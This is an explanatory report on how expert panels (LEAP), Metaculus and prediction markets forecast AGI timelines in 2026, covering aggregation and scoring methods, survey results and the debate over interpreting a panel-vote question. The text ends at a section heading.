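# Expert panels, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets on AI timelines in 2026

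## How forecasts about AI are collected, combined and scored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. Researchers can count computer chips and score AI systems on tests, but no one knows what count or score would amount to AGI, so they can't measure when it will arrive. Governments, companies and researchers still need a rough date to plan regulation, investment and research, so they consult people's judgments. Because individual judgments differ by decades, they mostly use combined ones.

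It is hard to decide whose judgments to combine. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, concludes that nobody is an expert in the ordinary sense on when AGI will arrive, and that each group of forecasters has different weaknesses. The heads of AI companies see the next systems first, but their need to raise money may bias their forecasts. Published AI researchers understand the technology, but skill with one kind of algorithm doesn't make anyone a good judge of trends across the field. Experienced forecasters know how to put numbers on uncertain events but may know little about AI.

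Most combined forecasts that circulated in 2026 came from surveys of selected panels, open websites where users can revise their forecasts at any time, or markets where people bet money.

### The panel survey

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The institute lists people in computer science, economics, the AI industry and AI policy whom policymakers would be likely to consult, and invites them to take part. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and reports each group's answers separately.

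Roughly once a month, the panelists receive five or six questions, with background data and the exact rules the institute will use to settle each one. Some questions call for a probability. For questions about a quantity, panelists usually give three values, which the true figure has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance, respectively, of falling below. Experts earn a flat fee of about $167 per completed survey, and superforecasters about $83. The institute adds prizes for accuracy and for well-argued written explanations. The accuracy prizes matter because, with only a flat fee, panelists would earn as much for careless answers as for careful ones, and those with a cause to promote would lose nothing by exaggerating.

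The institute normally summarises the answers with the median, which is the middle answer when they are listed in order. Suppose five people expect AGI in 2028, 2030, 2032, 2045 and 2090. The median is 2032. The mean, which is the sum divided by five, is 2045, and most of that thirteen-year gap comes from the 2090 answer. If that person says 2200 instead, the mean rises to 2067 and the median stays at 2032. If someone answers "never", the median can still be found by counting that answer as later than every date, but the mean can't be calculated. The median doesn't show how spread out the answers are. Five answers between 2031 and 2033 could have the same median as the scattered ones above, so a median date is not very informative without a range.

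When panelists divide 100% among several scenarios, the medians for those scenarios may not add up to 100%, so the institute uses means for these questions.

The median may not be the most accurate way to combine forecasts. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared many methods on three datasets, and most of them beat both the plain mean and the plain median. One well-known refinement moves the combined probability further from 50%. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of moving a 70% average up to 90%. The reasoning is that when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence, all of that evidence together supports a more confident forecast than their average. But choosing how far to move the probability requires a set of questions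 with known outcomes, which doesn't exist for AGI, so the median seems a sensible default for AGI forecasts.

Another problem with panels is that the people who reply differ from the people invited. Among the first LEAP respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a philosophical and social movement in which many people work on AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at leading AI labs, compared with 18% of invitees. The institute corrects for this by giving less weight to answers from over-represented groups. Murphy and colleagues found that this barely changed the headline results, but weighting can only correct for differences that were recorded.

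### The open platform

Anyone can sign up to Metaculus, a forecasting website, and enter a probability for an event or a curve of probabilities over possible dates. Users can change their forecasts until the question closes. The site publishes a "Community Prediction", which Metaculus describes as a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts.

The median forecast can move because people change their minds or because different people are in the pool. In an example from Metaculus, three users forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. When the user at 60% withdraws, the median falls to 50%, although nobody has changed their forecast. On a fixed panel, analysts can avoid this problem by comparing the same individuals across surveys. On an open platform, changes in the median are harder to interpret. 80,000 Hours also suspects that the users who forecast AGI there are unusually interested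 in AI.

Most Metaculus users compete for scores and rankings. Tournaments also pay cash, and the site's *Scores FAQ* explains how they divide it. A forecaster's score on a question depends on how much better the forecast was than other people's, averaged over the whole time the question was open, so a good early forecast earns more than a good late one. Each person's share of the prize money grows with the square of their total score, which favours people who answer many questions. The site hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens, because copying it would earn a respectable score with no effort.

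### The market

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. On Polymarket, one of the largest such exchanges, one dollar creates a "Yes" share and a "No" share. The Yes share pays $1 if the event happens, the No share pays $1 if it doesn't, and the losing share pays nothing. According to Polymarket's *How are prices calculated*, a market gets its first price when an offer for Yes and an offer for No add up to a dollar, such as 60 cents for Yes and 40 cents for No. After that, the displayed price is the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. With a best bid of 34 cents and a best asking price of 40 cents, Polymarket displays 37 cents and interprets it as a 37% chance. If the gap exceeds 10 cents, it shows the price of the last trade instead.

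Prediction markets reward forecasters with profit. A trader who believes the true chance is 50% can buy at 40 cents and expect to gain 10 cents a share, and the buying pushes the price up. Trading therefore combines the forecasts without anyone calculating a median, and people who stake more money have more influence.

Researchers have disputed for two decades whether a prediction market price is a probability. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, argued that when traders hold differing beliefs, a price is only a loose guide to their typical belief. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* replied that under a broad class of models the price is usually close to the traders' mean belief. But a mean belief can still be systematically wrong. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) examined 353 million trades on Polymarket and its rival Kalshi and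 concluded that the same price can represent different probabilities, depending on the subject, the time left and the amount of trading. Low trading volume is a particular concern for obscure questions. Kalshi's markets on individual seats in the House of Representatives ran for only six days, and *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) attributes their poor accuracy to low volume, which left traders little money to make by correcting a wrong price.

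Money isn't necessary for good forecasts. Mellers and colleagues ran markets and probability surveys side by side in the tournaments described next, and the best surveys, combined by the best methods, often matched or beat the markets.

### Where superforecasters come from

In the 1980s Tetlock noticed that eminent Cold War analysts contradicted one another on basic points. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock began collecting checkable political and economic predictions from experts and waited to see which came true. The experts' predictions were hardly better than chance.

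Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting hundreds of world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and won every year. At the end of each year it grouped the most accurate 2% into elite teams. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) called these people "super forecasters" in *Forecasting Tournaments*.

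*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the top 2% of forecasters stayed accurate year after year, over hundreds of questions. If their success had been luck, they should have slipped back towards the average the following year. The best single behavioural sign of a good forecaster was how often the person updated their forecasts. LEAP's superforecasters come mostly from that top 2%, with some added later from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

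There is a decent case that forecasting skill would carry over to AI. The tournament questions ranged from pandemics to economic shifts, and the useful habits (looking for comparable past cases, seeking out contrary evidence, revising often) aren't specific to any one subject. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* mentions a group of practised non-experts on Metaculus who appear to have beaten infectious-disease modellers on several questions about the virus.

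The case against relying on superforecasters for AGI timelines is that they earned their record on a different kind of question. Hanea and colleagues note that the IARPA questions typically had an answer within twelve months. The events often had some rough precedent, and the forecasters got regular feedback on their mistakes. AGI may be decades away and has no close precedent. Outsiders tend to assume that things will go on much as before, which works well for most elections and ceasefires but could fail badly for a technology that is changing fast.

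### Settling and scoring a forecast

Resolution is the ruling on how a question turned out, made under criteria fixed in advance. One LEAP question concerns the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Its criteria call for using figures from Epoch AI, which developed the test. They also provide for a ruling with at least three outside experts if Epoch AI stops reporting, and for an adjustment if an AI system has trained on the problems. The institute still had to discard another question, about AI in schools, because panelists read it in opposite ways. On Metaculus, administrators make the rulings. They declare a question ambiguous if the facts remain unclear and annul it if its wording or one of its assumptions proves faulty. In both cases, nobody receives a score.

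The standard score for a probability is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Saying 50% every time earns 0.25 every time. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. (The formula for the IARPA tournaments adds the squared gap for the event to the squared gap for its opposite, which doubles every figure, so scores from different studies are comparable only if they use the same form.)

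Squaring the error gives forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect an average score of 0.21. If the same person exaggerates to 90%, the expected score worsens to 0.25. A rule that awarded points equal to the probability placed on the actual outcome would reward that person for claiming 100%. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which also rewards honest forecasts but penalizes false certainty much more heavily. When an event fails to happen, forecasts of 99% and 99.9% have nearly identical Brier scores, 0.980 and 0.998, but the logarithmic penalty rises by half, from 4.6 to 6.9.

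Forecasters can also be judged on their calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The same idea applies to ranges. An 80% interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the true value, so over many questions about eight in ten such ranges should contain it. If only five in ten do, the forecaster is overconfident. A well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella. The Brier score rewards calibration, but it also rewards forecasters for moving towards 0% or 100% when they have good reason to.

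Scores also depend on how hard the questions were. In Harford's example, it is easier to forecast whether Scotland will declare independence within weeks than whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030. LEAP's prize rules adjust for difficulty.

### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

These scoring methods don't work for forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because nobody can score a forecast of 2050 until AGI arrives or that year passes. It would be impractical for the institute to wait that long to award prize money. Even once a question resolves, neither outcome refutes a person who gave AGI a 20% chance by 2030.

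Forecasters can score short-range questions as a substitute for distant ones and see who does well. LEAP asks both kinds. In spring 2026, for instance, it asked what length of software task AI would complete reliably by the end of that year. Murphy and colleagues plan to study how short-run accuracy relates to people's long-run views. The inference from short-run to long-run accuracy is weak, because a panelist may get next December's test result right by extending a trend line, which is no evidence of knowing whether the trend will hold for twenty years.

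The other substitute is to ask forecasters what a future panel will say. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's members will agree that AGI exists, and then the year in which this would happen. Votes can be counted, but the panel could be slow to recognise AGI or quick to declare it.

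Questions that ask panelists to predict how the panel will judge events are easy to misreport. An early LEAP question asked what share of panelists would, in 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events. The average answer was 23%, which the first version of the white paper presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panelist could think rapid progress very unlikely and still expect about a quarter of the panel to choose it. The institute later corrected the wording.

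Reciprocal scoring rewards accuracy without needing an outcome. A forecaster earns more the closer the forecast comes to that of another group working on the same question. The hope is that forecasters who expect the other group to be careful will do best by giving a careful answer themselves. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, ordinary scoring against outcomes, or unscored judgment. Reciprocal scoring clearly beat unscored judgment and did slightly worse than ordinary scoring, though that difference could be due to chance. If both groups share a mistake, the method would pay them for repeating it. LEAP did not use reciprocal scoring in its first three rounds.

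The forecast date also depends on what counts as AGI, and definitions vary across surveys, platforms and markets. In a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers, cited by 80,000 Hours, the median forecast was a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better or more cheaply than people. The researchers gave only a 20% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2079. The two answers should be close, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, but the difference in wording put them decades apart.

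## What the LEAP expert panel forecast in 2026

When the Forecasting Research Institute published LEAP's first results in November 2025, the panel had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. Forty-one of the computer scientists and 54 of the economists are professors, and 20 of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Even when weighted to match the US population, the public group is not fully representative of it, because the institute drew the group largely from people who had been especially engaged in earlier studies.

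LEAP asks its questions in rounds called waves. In the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues collected 1.7 million words of written reasons for the forecasts. They found that about half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so someone who knew which expert to trust would still face a wide range of possible outcomes.

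Wave 4, on AI research and development, closed in December 2025. The next waves covered security and geopolitics, the economy and robotics. Wave 8 (20 April to 11 May 2026) covered AGI timelines, Wave 9 (19 May to 10 June) covered major risks, and Wave 10 (16 June to 7 July) covered the benefits of AI.

### The AGI forecast

For Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

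In a footnote to the same post, the institute defines the target differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating top human performance is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but the footnote sets no cost limit, which makes the target easier to meet. Panelists presumably answered the fuller version, which includes the cost limit.

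The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, on the same assumption, a 50% chance of it happening by 2047.

It's easy to misquote 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. It is a conditional date, and the other 20% covers futures in which AGI never comes, comes after 2100, or comes without a majority of the panel recognising it. Multiplying by 0.8 gives the unconditional chances:

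- by 2039, 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050, 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065, 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The chance therefore reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065, probably in the late 2050s.

This is only approximate, because the panelist with the median probability may not be the one with the median date. Suppose three panelists give chances of 100%, 80% and 50% that AGI will ever arrive, and chances of 50%, 90% and 20% that it will arrive by 2050 if it ever does. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panelist's two figures gives unconditional chances of 50%, 72% and 10%, and their median is 50%. The institute could find the panel's actual median by doing this multiplication for each panelist first.

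On either reading, the panel is far more cautious than the people who run AI companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. The median expert in Wave 8 gave about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

### Expected impact and software tasks

In Wave 8, the institute also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 for the first time. The question is how large AI's impact will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 (century), agriculture is at level 9 (millennium), and the rise of humans is at level 10.

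The table shows the average expected level for people who answered both times, along with median forecasts for software tasks.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact by 2040, asked in summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Impact by 2040, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Year AI first achieves 80% success on eight-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest tasks done with 80% success by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

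The institute compared answers from the same 264 experts and superforecasters, so new participants can't explain the rise in expected impact. The rise was small. About three-quarters of participants ended up within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The clearest change was in the level participants thought most likely. The share of experts choosing "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%, and the most common choice among superforecasters moved from technology of the decade to technology of the century.

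The panel's forecasts rose slightly over nine months of fast AI progress. Experts as a whole now give a 70% chance that AI will reach at least level 8, up from 63% the summer before, and a 35% chance that it will reach level 9 or 10, up from 32%. These two comparisons cover slightly different sets of people.

The software questions use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR times how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate. When Wave 8 opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and most of the way to the other two medians.

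The experts' two software forecasts together imply that progress will slow sharply after 2026. The rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December 2026 is slightly more than one doubling in about eight months. The rise from 3.4 to 8 hours is also slightly more than one doubling, but the median expert allowed until 2030 for it. Either many experts expect this slowdown, or they didn't check their two answers against each other. The superforecasters' answers imply a milder slowdown, with the second doubling taking up to two years.

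### The dispute over "23%"

LEAP's best-known forecast for 2030 comes from its first wave and is harder to interpret than these. Panelists read descriptions of three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. The "moderate" scenario lies in between. Panelists then estimated what percentage of the LEAP panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. On average, the experts estimated 28% for slow and 23% for rapid.

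Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that the institute had first reported this 23% as a probability, and the blogger titotal explained the error in detail on the forum. A panelist who gives rapid progress a 25% chance might expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so that panelist's best answer is the average of the two shares, weighted by their chances, which is 35% (0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20%), not 25%.

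The published figure of 23% is compatible with very different beliefs about the chance of rapid progress. A panelist with the same view of the panel who answers 23% would put that chance at only 5%. Another panelist could put it at 46% and still answer 23%, by expecting half the panel to recognise rapid progress if it comes and nobody to choose it otherwise.

This assumes that panelists answered the question as written, which titotal doubts. The question was three and a half pages long, nearly all of it describing the scenarios, and it didn't end with a reminder of what panelists were being asked. One superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, admitted misreading it. A footnote in the white paper also wrongly describes it as a question about the probability of the panel's choice.

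Bouchard also objected that even the slowest scenario included a lot of progress, which the correction didn't address. The lack of a slower option may have led people to treat that much progress as a minimum. Bouchard put the chance of reaching even the slow scenario by the end of 2030 well below one in a thousand, and gave its household robots as the main example. Metaculus users' median date for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032, and a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism about robotics expected one around 2035.

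One of the white paper's authors replied that a panelist who expected less progress could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached that scenario. The scenario's software requirements do now look easy to meet. A system that succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks, as Mythos did in May 2026, can probably complete half of much longer ones. But the scenario combines these with requirements for robots, which better support Bouchard's argument.

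The institute corrected the wording but defended the question, because it can score forecasts of a panel vote even if people disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Co-author Ezra Karger gave the example of a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Bob's forecast of what his peers will say is still useful, and researchers can reward him for accuracy. Karger added that each of the report's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence, so this question doesn't change them much.

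titotal accepted that last point, but replied that one number can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. An answer of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel completely and thinks rapid progress is a coin toss, or from someone who thinks panelists will choose at random. The critics are right about this, and the remedy titotal proposed is cheap: ask people directly for the probability of each scenario, then add a question about the panel that the institute can score.

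### The same scenarios, asked as probabilities

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey, came closer to asking directly how likely different scenarios were. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it presented slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 to 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best overall match, and the three probabilities had to add up to 100%.

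Economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Superforecasters were more sceptical, with 45% on slow and 13% on rapid. Of these three groups, the public gave rapid progress the highest chance, at 18%. AI specialists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined 62%, almost the same as the economists' 61%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a blog summary of the paper.

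These figures are lower than LEAP's 23% for rapid progress and higher than its 28% for slow progress. We would expect this if titotal is right, since anyone who expects the panel to be divided will assign some share of it to every scenario, however unlikely. But the two surveys reached different people at different times, so the differences may have other causes.

The economists' sample is also small. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 finished a survey that took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger and less cited than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. Reweighting for experience and region barely changed the main results.

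The median economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress but expected US growth of 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, close to the recent rate. The economists' most common explanation was that AI's effects would be delayed, as electricity and personal computers took decades to show up in productivity figures. Even assuming rapid progress, they expected growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, while the AI specialists expected 5.3%. Karger and colleagues calculated that disagreement about long-run outcomes comes mostly from different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less from different views of how soon it will arrive.

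LEAP's own experts were closer to the AI specialists. The median expert in Wave 10 expected advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

### How the groups differ

An expert's field is a weak predictor of their forecasts. In LEAP's first three waves, the institute compared its four expert groups on every question about the pace of progress and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. Economists weren't clearly more sceptical than computer scientists on these questions, and people in the industry weren't clearly more excited.

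Superforecasters and experts have also mostly agreed. Where they differed in the early waves, experts usually expected more progress, and they still did in Wave 4, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after that survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored higher on one coding test than either group had forecast. By Wave 8, superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts for AGI and for eight-hour software tasks. They had also raised their forecasts of AI's impact by nearly twice as much as experts had, though from a lower starting point.

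In Wave 5, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat human superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. The institute called superforecasters the most "bullish" group, but Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputed that description. Many of those who gave early dates had also written that such a win would mean little. The human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, many of the questions concern data-rich subjects such as weather and share prices, and with new systems tested every two weeks, one might beat the human scores by luck. Good Judgment has an interest because it sells superforecasters' work, but the written reasons support its argument that an early date doesn't always reflect a bolder view of AI.

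The public differs from experts and superforecasters much more than those two groups differ from each other. In the first three waves, the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. It also expects less harm of some kinds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the public gave a 35% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% from experts and 70% from superforecasters.

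The public is less hopeful about AI overall than experts or superforecasters. In Wave 8, 42% of the public expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Most experts thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions, while slightly more of the public expected it to make people worse at them than better. About two-thirds of both the public and experts expected people to get worse at forming personal relationships, compared with only half of superforecasters.

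## How Metaculus and prediction markets dated AGI during 2026

In early December 2026, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was 15 April 2030, about twenty years before the LEAP experts' median date for AGI. The two groups answered very different questions. LEAP's experts forecast when AI would outperform skilled professionals across most non-physical work, while Metaculus users forecast when a single system would pass four specific tests.

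### The two questions

Metaculus has run two AGI questions since 2020. The easier one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). It requires one system to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges hold text conversations and try to tell the machine from a person
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences such as "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the system must work out what "it" refers to
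- match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten past papers
- explore all 24 rooms of the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), also has four tests. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, a saved copy on an AI safety reference site, preserves most of the wording. The Turing test lasts two hours and includes images and audio, and the judges are instructed to ask difficult questions that favour the humans. The system must also control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from ordinary instructions. It must average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many subjects and score highly on coding problems like those used in job interviews.

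Metaculus resolves each question as a whole, so there is no official tally of the tests that AI has passed. The written tests now look easy. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics in 2023, where about 600 would have been enough, and leading models scored above 90% on the exam questions by 2024. But models trained on much of the internet have probably seen more than ten past SAT papers, so an AI could be far better at mathematics than the question requires and still fail under the rule about past papers.

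The model car is probably the main reason why the general question has the later date. The other large difference between the questions is the tougher Turing test, and language models are much closer to passing that than robots are to building intricate kits. Another Metaculus question points the same way. In the second half of 2026, its users expected superintelligent AI 28 months after weakly general AI. Added to their median for weakly general AI, that gives January 2030, ten months before their median for the general question at the time. Taken literally, they expected a superintelligence before a system that could pass all four tests, including the model car. (Adding medians is only a rough method, and the superintelligence question had 357 forecasters, compared with about 1,900 for the general one.)

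### How the dates moved

The table gives medians from dated copies of the Metaculus pages, with the middle 50% range in brackets where the copy includes it. Users put a 25% chance on dates before that range and 25% on dates after it.

| Date of copy | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | – | Apr 2030 (Oct 2026 to Apr 2038) |
| 31 August 2025 | Apr 2027 (Jan 2026 to Jun 2030) | – |
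| 30 October 2025 | Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 (Oct 2028 to Jun 2045) |
| 26 February 2026 | – | Apr 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | – | Sep 2032 |
| 20 March 2026 | Apr 2028 | Aug 2032 |
| 26 July or 26 October 2026 | Sep 2027 (Sep 2026 to Nov 2029) | Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 to Oct 2036) |
| Early December 2026 | – | Apr 2030 |

The record has a gap of at least four months after 20 March, and the copy that follows it carries two conflicting dates.

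The general median moved more than three years later during 2025, then more than three years earlier between October 2025 and December 2026. The December 2026 median is only eleven days after the one from early 2025, but April 2030 was about five years away in early 2025 and is little more than three years away in December 2026.

Most of the change came from users giving less weight to distant dates. Between October 2025 and the July or October copy, the early end of the general question's range moved earlier by less than seven months and the late end by almost nine years, shrinking the range from nearly 17 years to about eight and a half. Metaculus users became much more confident that this kind of AI would arrive by the late 2030s, but only slightly more inclined to expect it before 2028.

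The median forecast for weak AGI moved later until at least March 2026, then moved earlier by seven months. It was still no earlier than the August 2025 median.

### What moved them

Metaculus doesn't require users to give reasons for their forecasts, so most explanations of why the general median moved are guesses, though the dates rule some out. The median had already fallen from April 2033 to September 2032 by the middle of March, nearly two months before METR published its result for Anthropic's Mythos model. That result may have contributed to the larger fall that followed, but it can't have started the trend.

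The effect of the autumn's mathematical proofs is harder to judge. About four-fifths of the drop since February had happened by the time of the copy from either July or October. The proofs could explain some of that drop if the copy is from October, but they came too late to explain any of it if the copy is from July. Neither Metaculus question tests research mathematics, so the proofs could only have mattered as a sign of how fast AI was improving in general.

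Metaculus's published list of factors that users consider important is the nearest thing to a documented cause. In December it included a 10 November post titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" by the AI Futures Project, which publishes regular AI forecasts. The list is weak evidence. A collapse in funding for AI companies is labelled "hastens" and reliable AI agents "delays", which is presumably the wrong way round. An entry also shows only that somebody thought the factor mattered, not that anyone changed a forecast because of it.

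A change in who was forecasting could also have moved the median. The number of people who had ever answered the general question rose only from about 1,800 to about 1,900 during the year, but recent forecasts count for more, so a fairly small group of active users could have shifted the result.

The best evidence that opinions really changed comes from individuals who publish repeated forecasts. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, a comparison by the forecasting company FutureSearch, found that most of them, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, moved their dates later during 2025. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier. FutureSearch attributes this shift to rapid progress at Anthropic, which fits the timing but is one observer's impression.

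The trend continued in the autumn. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a log of AI news, recorded in October that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, now put AGI two to three years away, having earlier said five to ten. Metaculus users may have been following people like Hassabis, or they may all have been reacting to the same news.

### Bets on an announcement

The AGI contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket pay out if OpenAI says it has built AGI, which is a different event from anyone building it. OpenAI could make the announcement early for publicity or delay it for legal reasons. If Anthropic or Google built AGI first and OpenAI said nothing about its own systems, "Yes" would lose.

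Kalshi's rule is one sentence long. The contract pays if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI, and Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a trading page for the contract, names OpenAI as the source that verifies the outcome. The 2024 and 2025 versions both resolved "No". Prices for the later deadlines barely moved in early 2026:

| Announcement | Late February | Early April |
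|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 16% | 15% |
| Before 2028 | 28% | 26% |
| Before 2030 | 48% | 44% |

Even the drop from 48% to 44% may not be real. The February prices listed by Octagon AI, a market analysis site, were 48 cents for Yes and 57 cents for No, which add up to $1.05. If these were asking prices, someone selling Yes would have received about 43 cents, and the midpoint between the buying and selling prices was already below 46 cents.

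Polymarket's contract resolves to Yes if OpenAI "or an official representative" announces before 2027 that it has achieved AGI. Struct's trading-data page, *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, lists official information from OpenAI as the primary source for deciding the outcome, though a consensus of credible reporting also counts. The contract's price implied a 16% chance in late April and was between 11.6 and 13 cents around 11 June.

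The approaching deadline can explain almost all of this fall, without any loss of confidence among traders. If the chance of an announcement was the same every day, a price of 16% in late April should have dropped to about 13% by 11 June because less time was left.

All of these prices predate OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it marked the beginning of the "AGI era". A trader holding Yes could argue that an AGI era can't begin without an AGI, while a trader holding No could answer that OpenAI described a period without saying it had created such a system. The No reading seems closer to the rules, but the contracts would be better if they specified what OpenAI had to say for Yes to win.

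### Bets on a capability

Manifold, where people trade with play money, has markets on AGI itself. One of them, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, copies its tests from Metaculus. Around April 2026 it showed an expected year of 2036, about four years later than the Metaculus median at the time. Part of the difference arises because Manifold shows a mean, on a scale that runs to 2100, rather than a median. The market had only 23 traders.

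Manifold's yearly AGI markets use a looser test. *Forecasting AGI*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, quotes their definition, which requires an AI that can "theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can". This is closer to what most people mean by AGI than a test that includes building a model Ferrari, but it leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever settles the market. In late 2025, Manifold traders thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive before 2036, according to The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI*.

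Play money removes the fear of financial loss, though traders may still care about their reputations. Traders also don't have to tie up real money for years, which is a serious problem in markets on distant events.

### Why a distant event can have a misleading price

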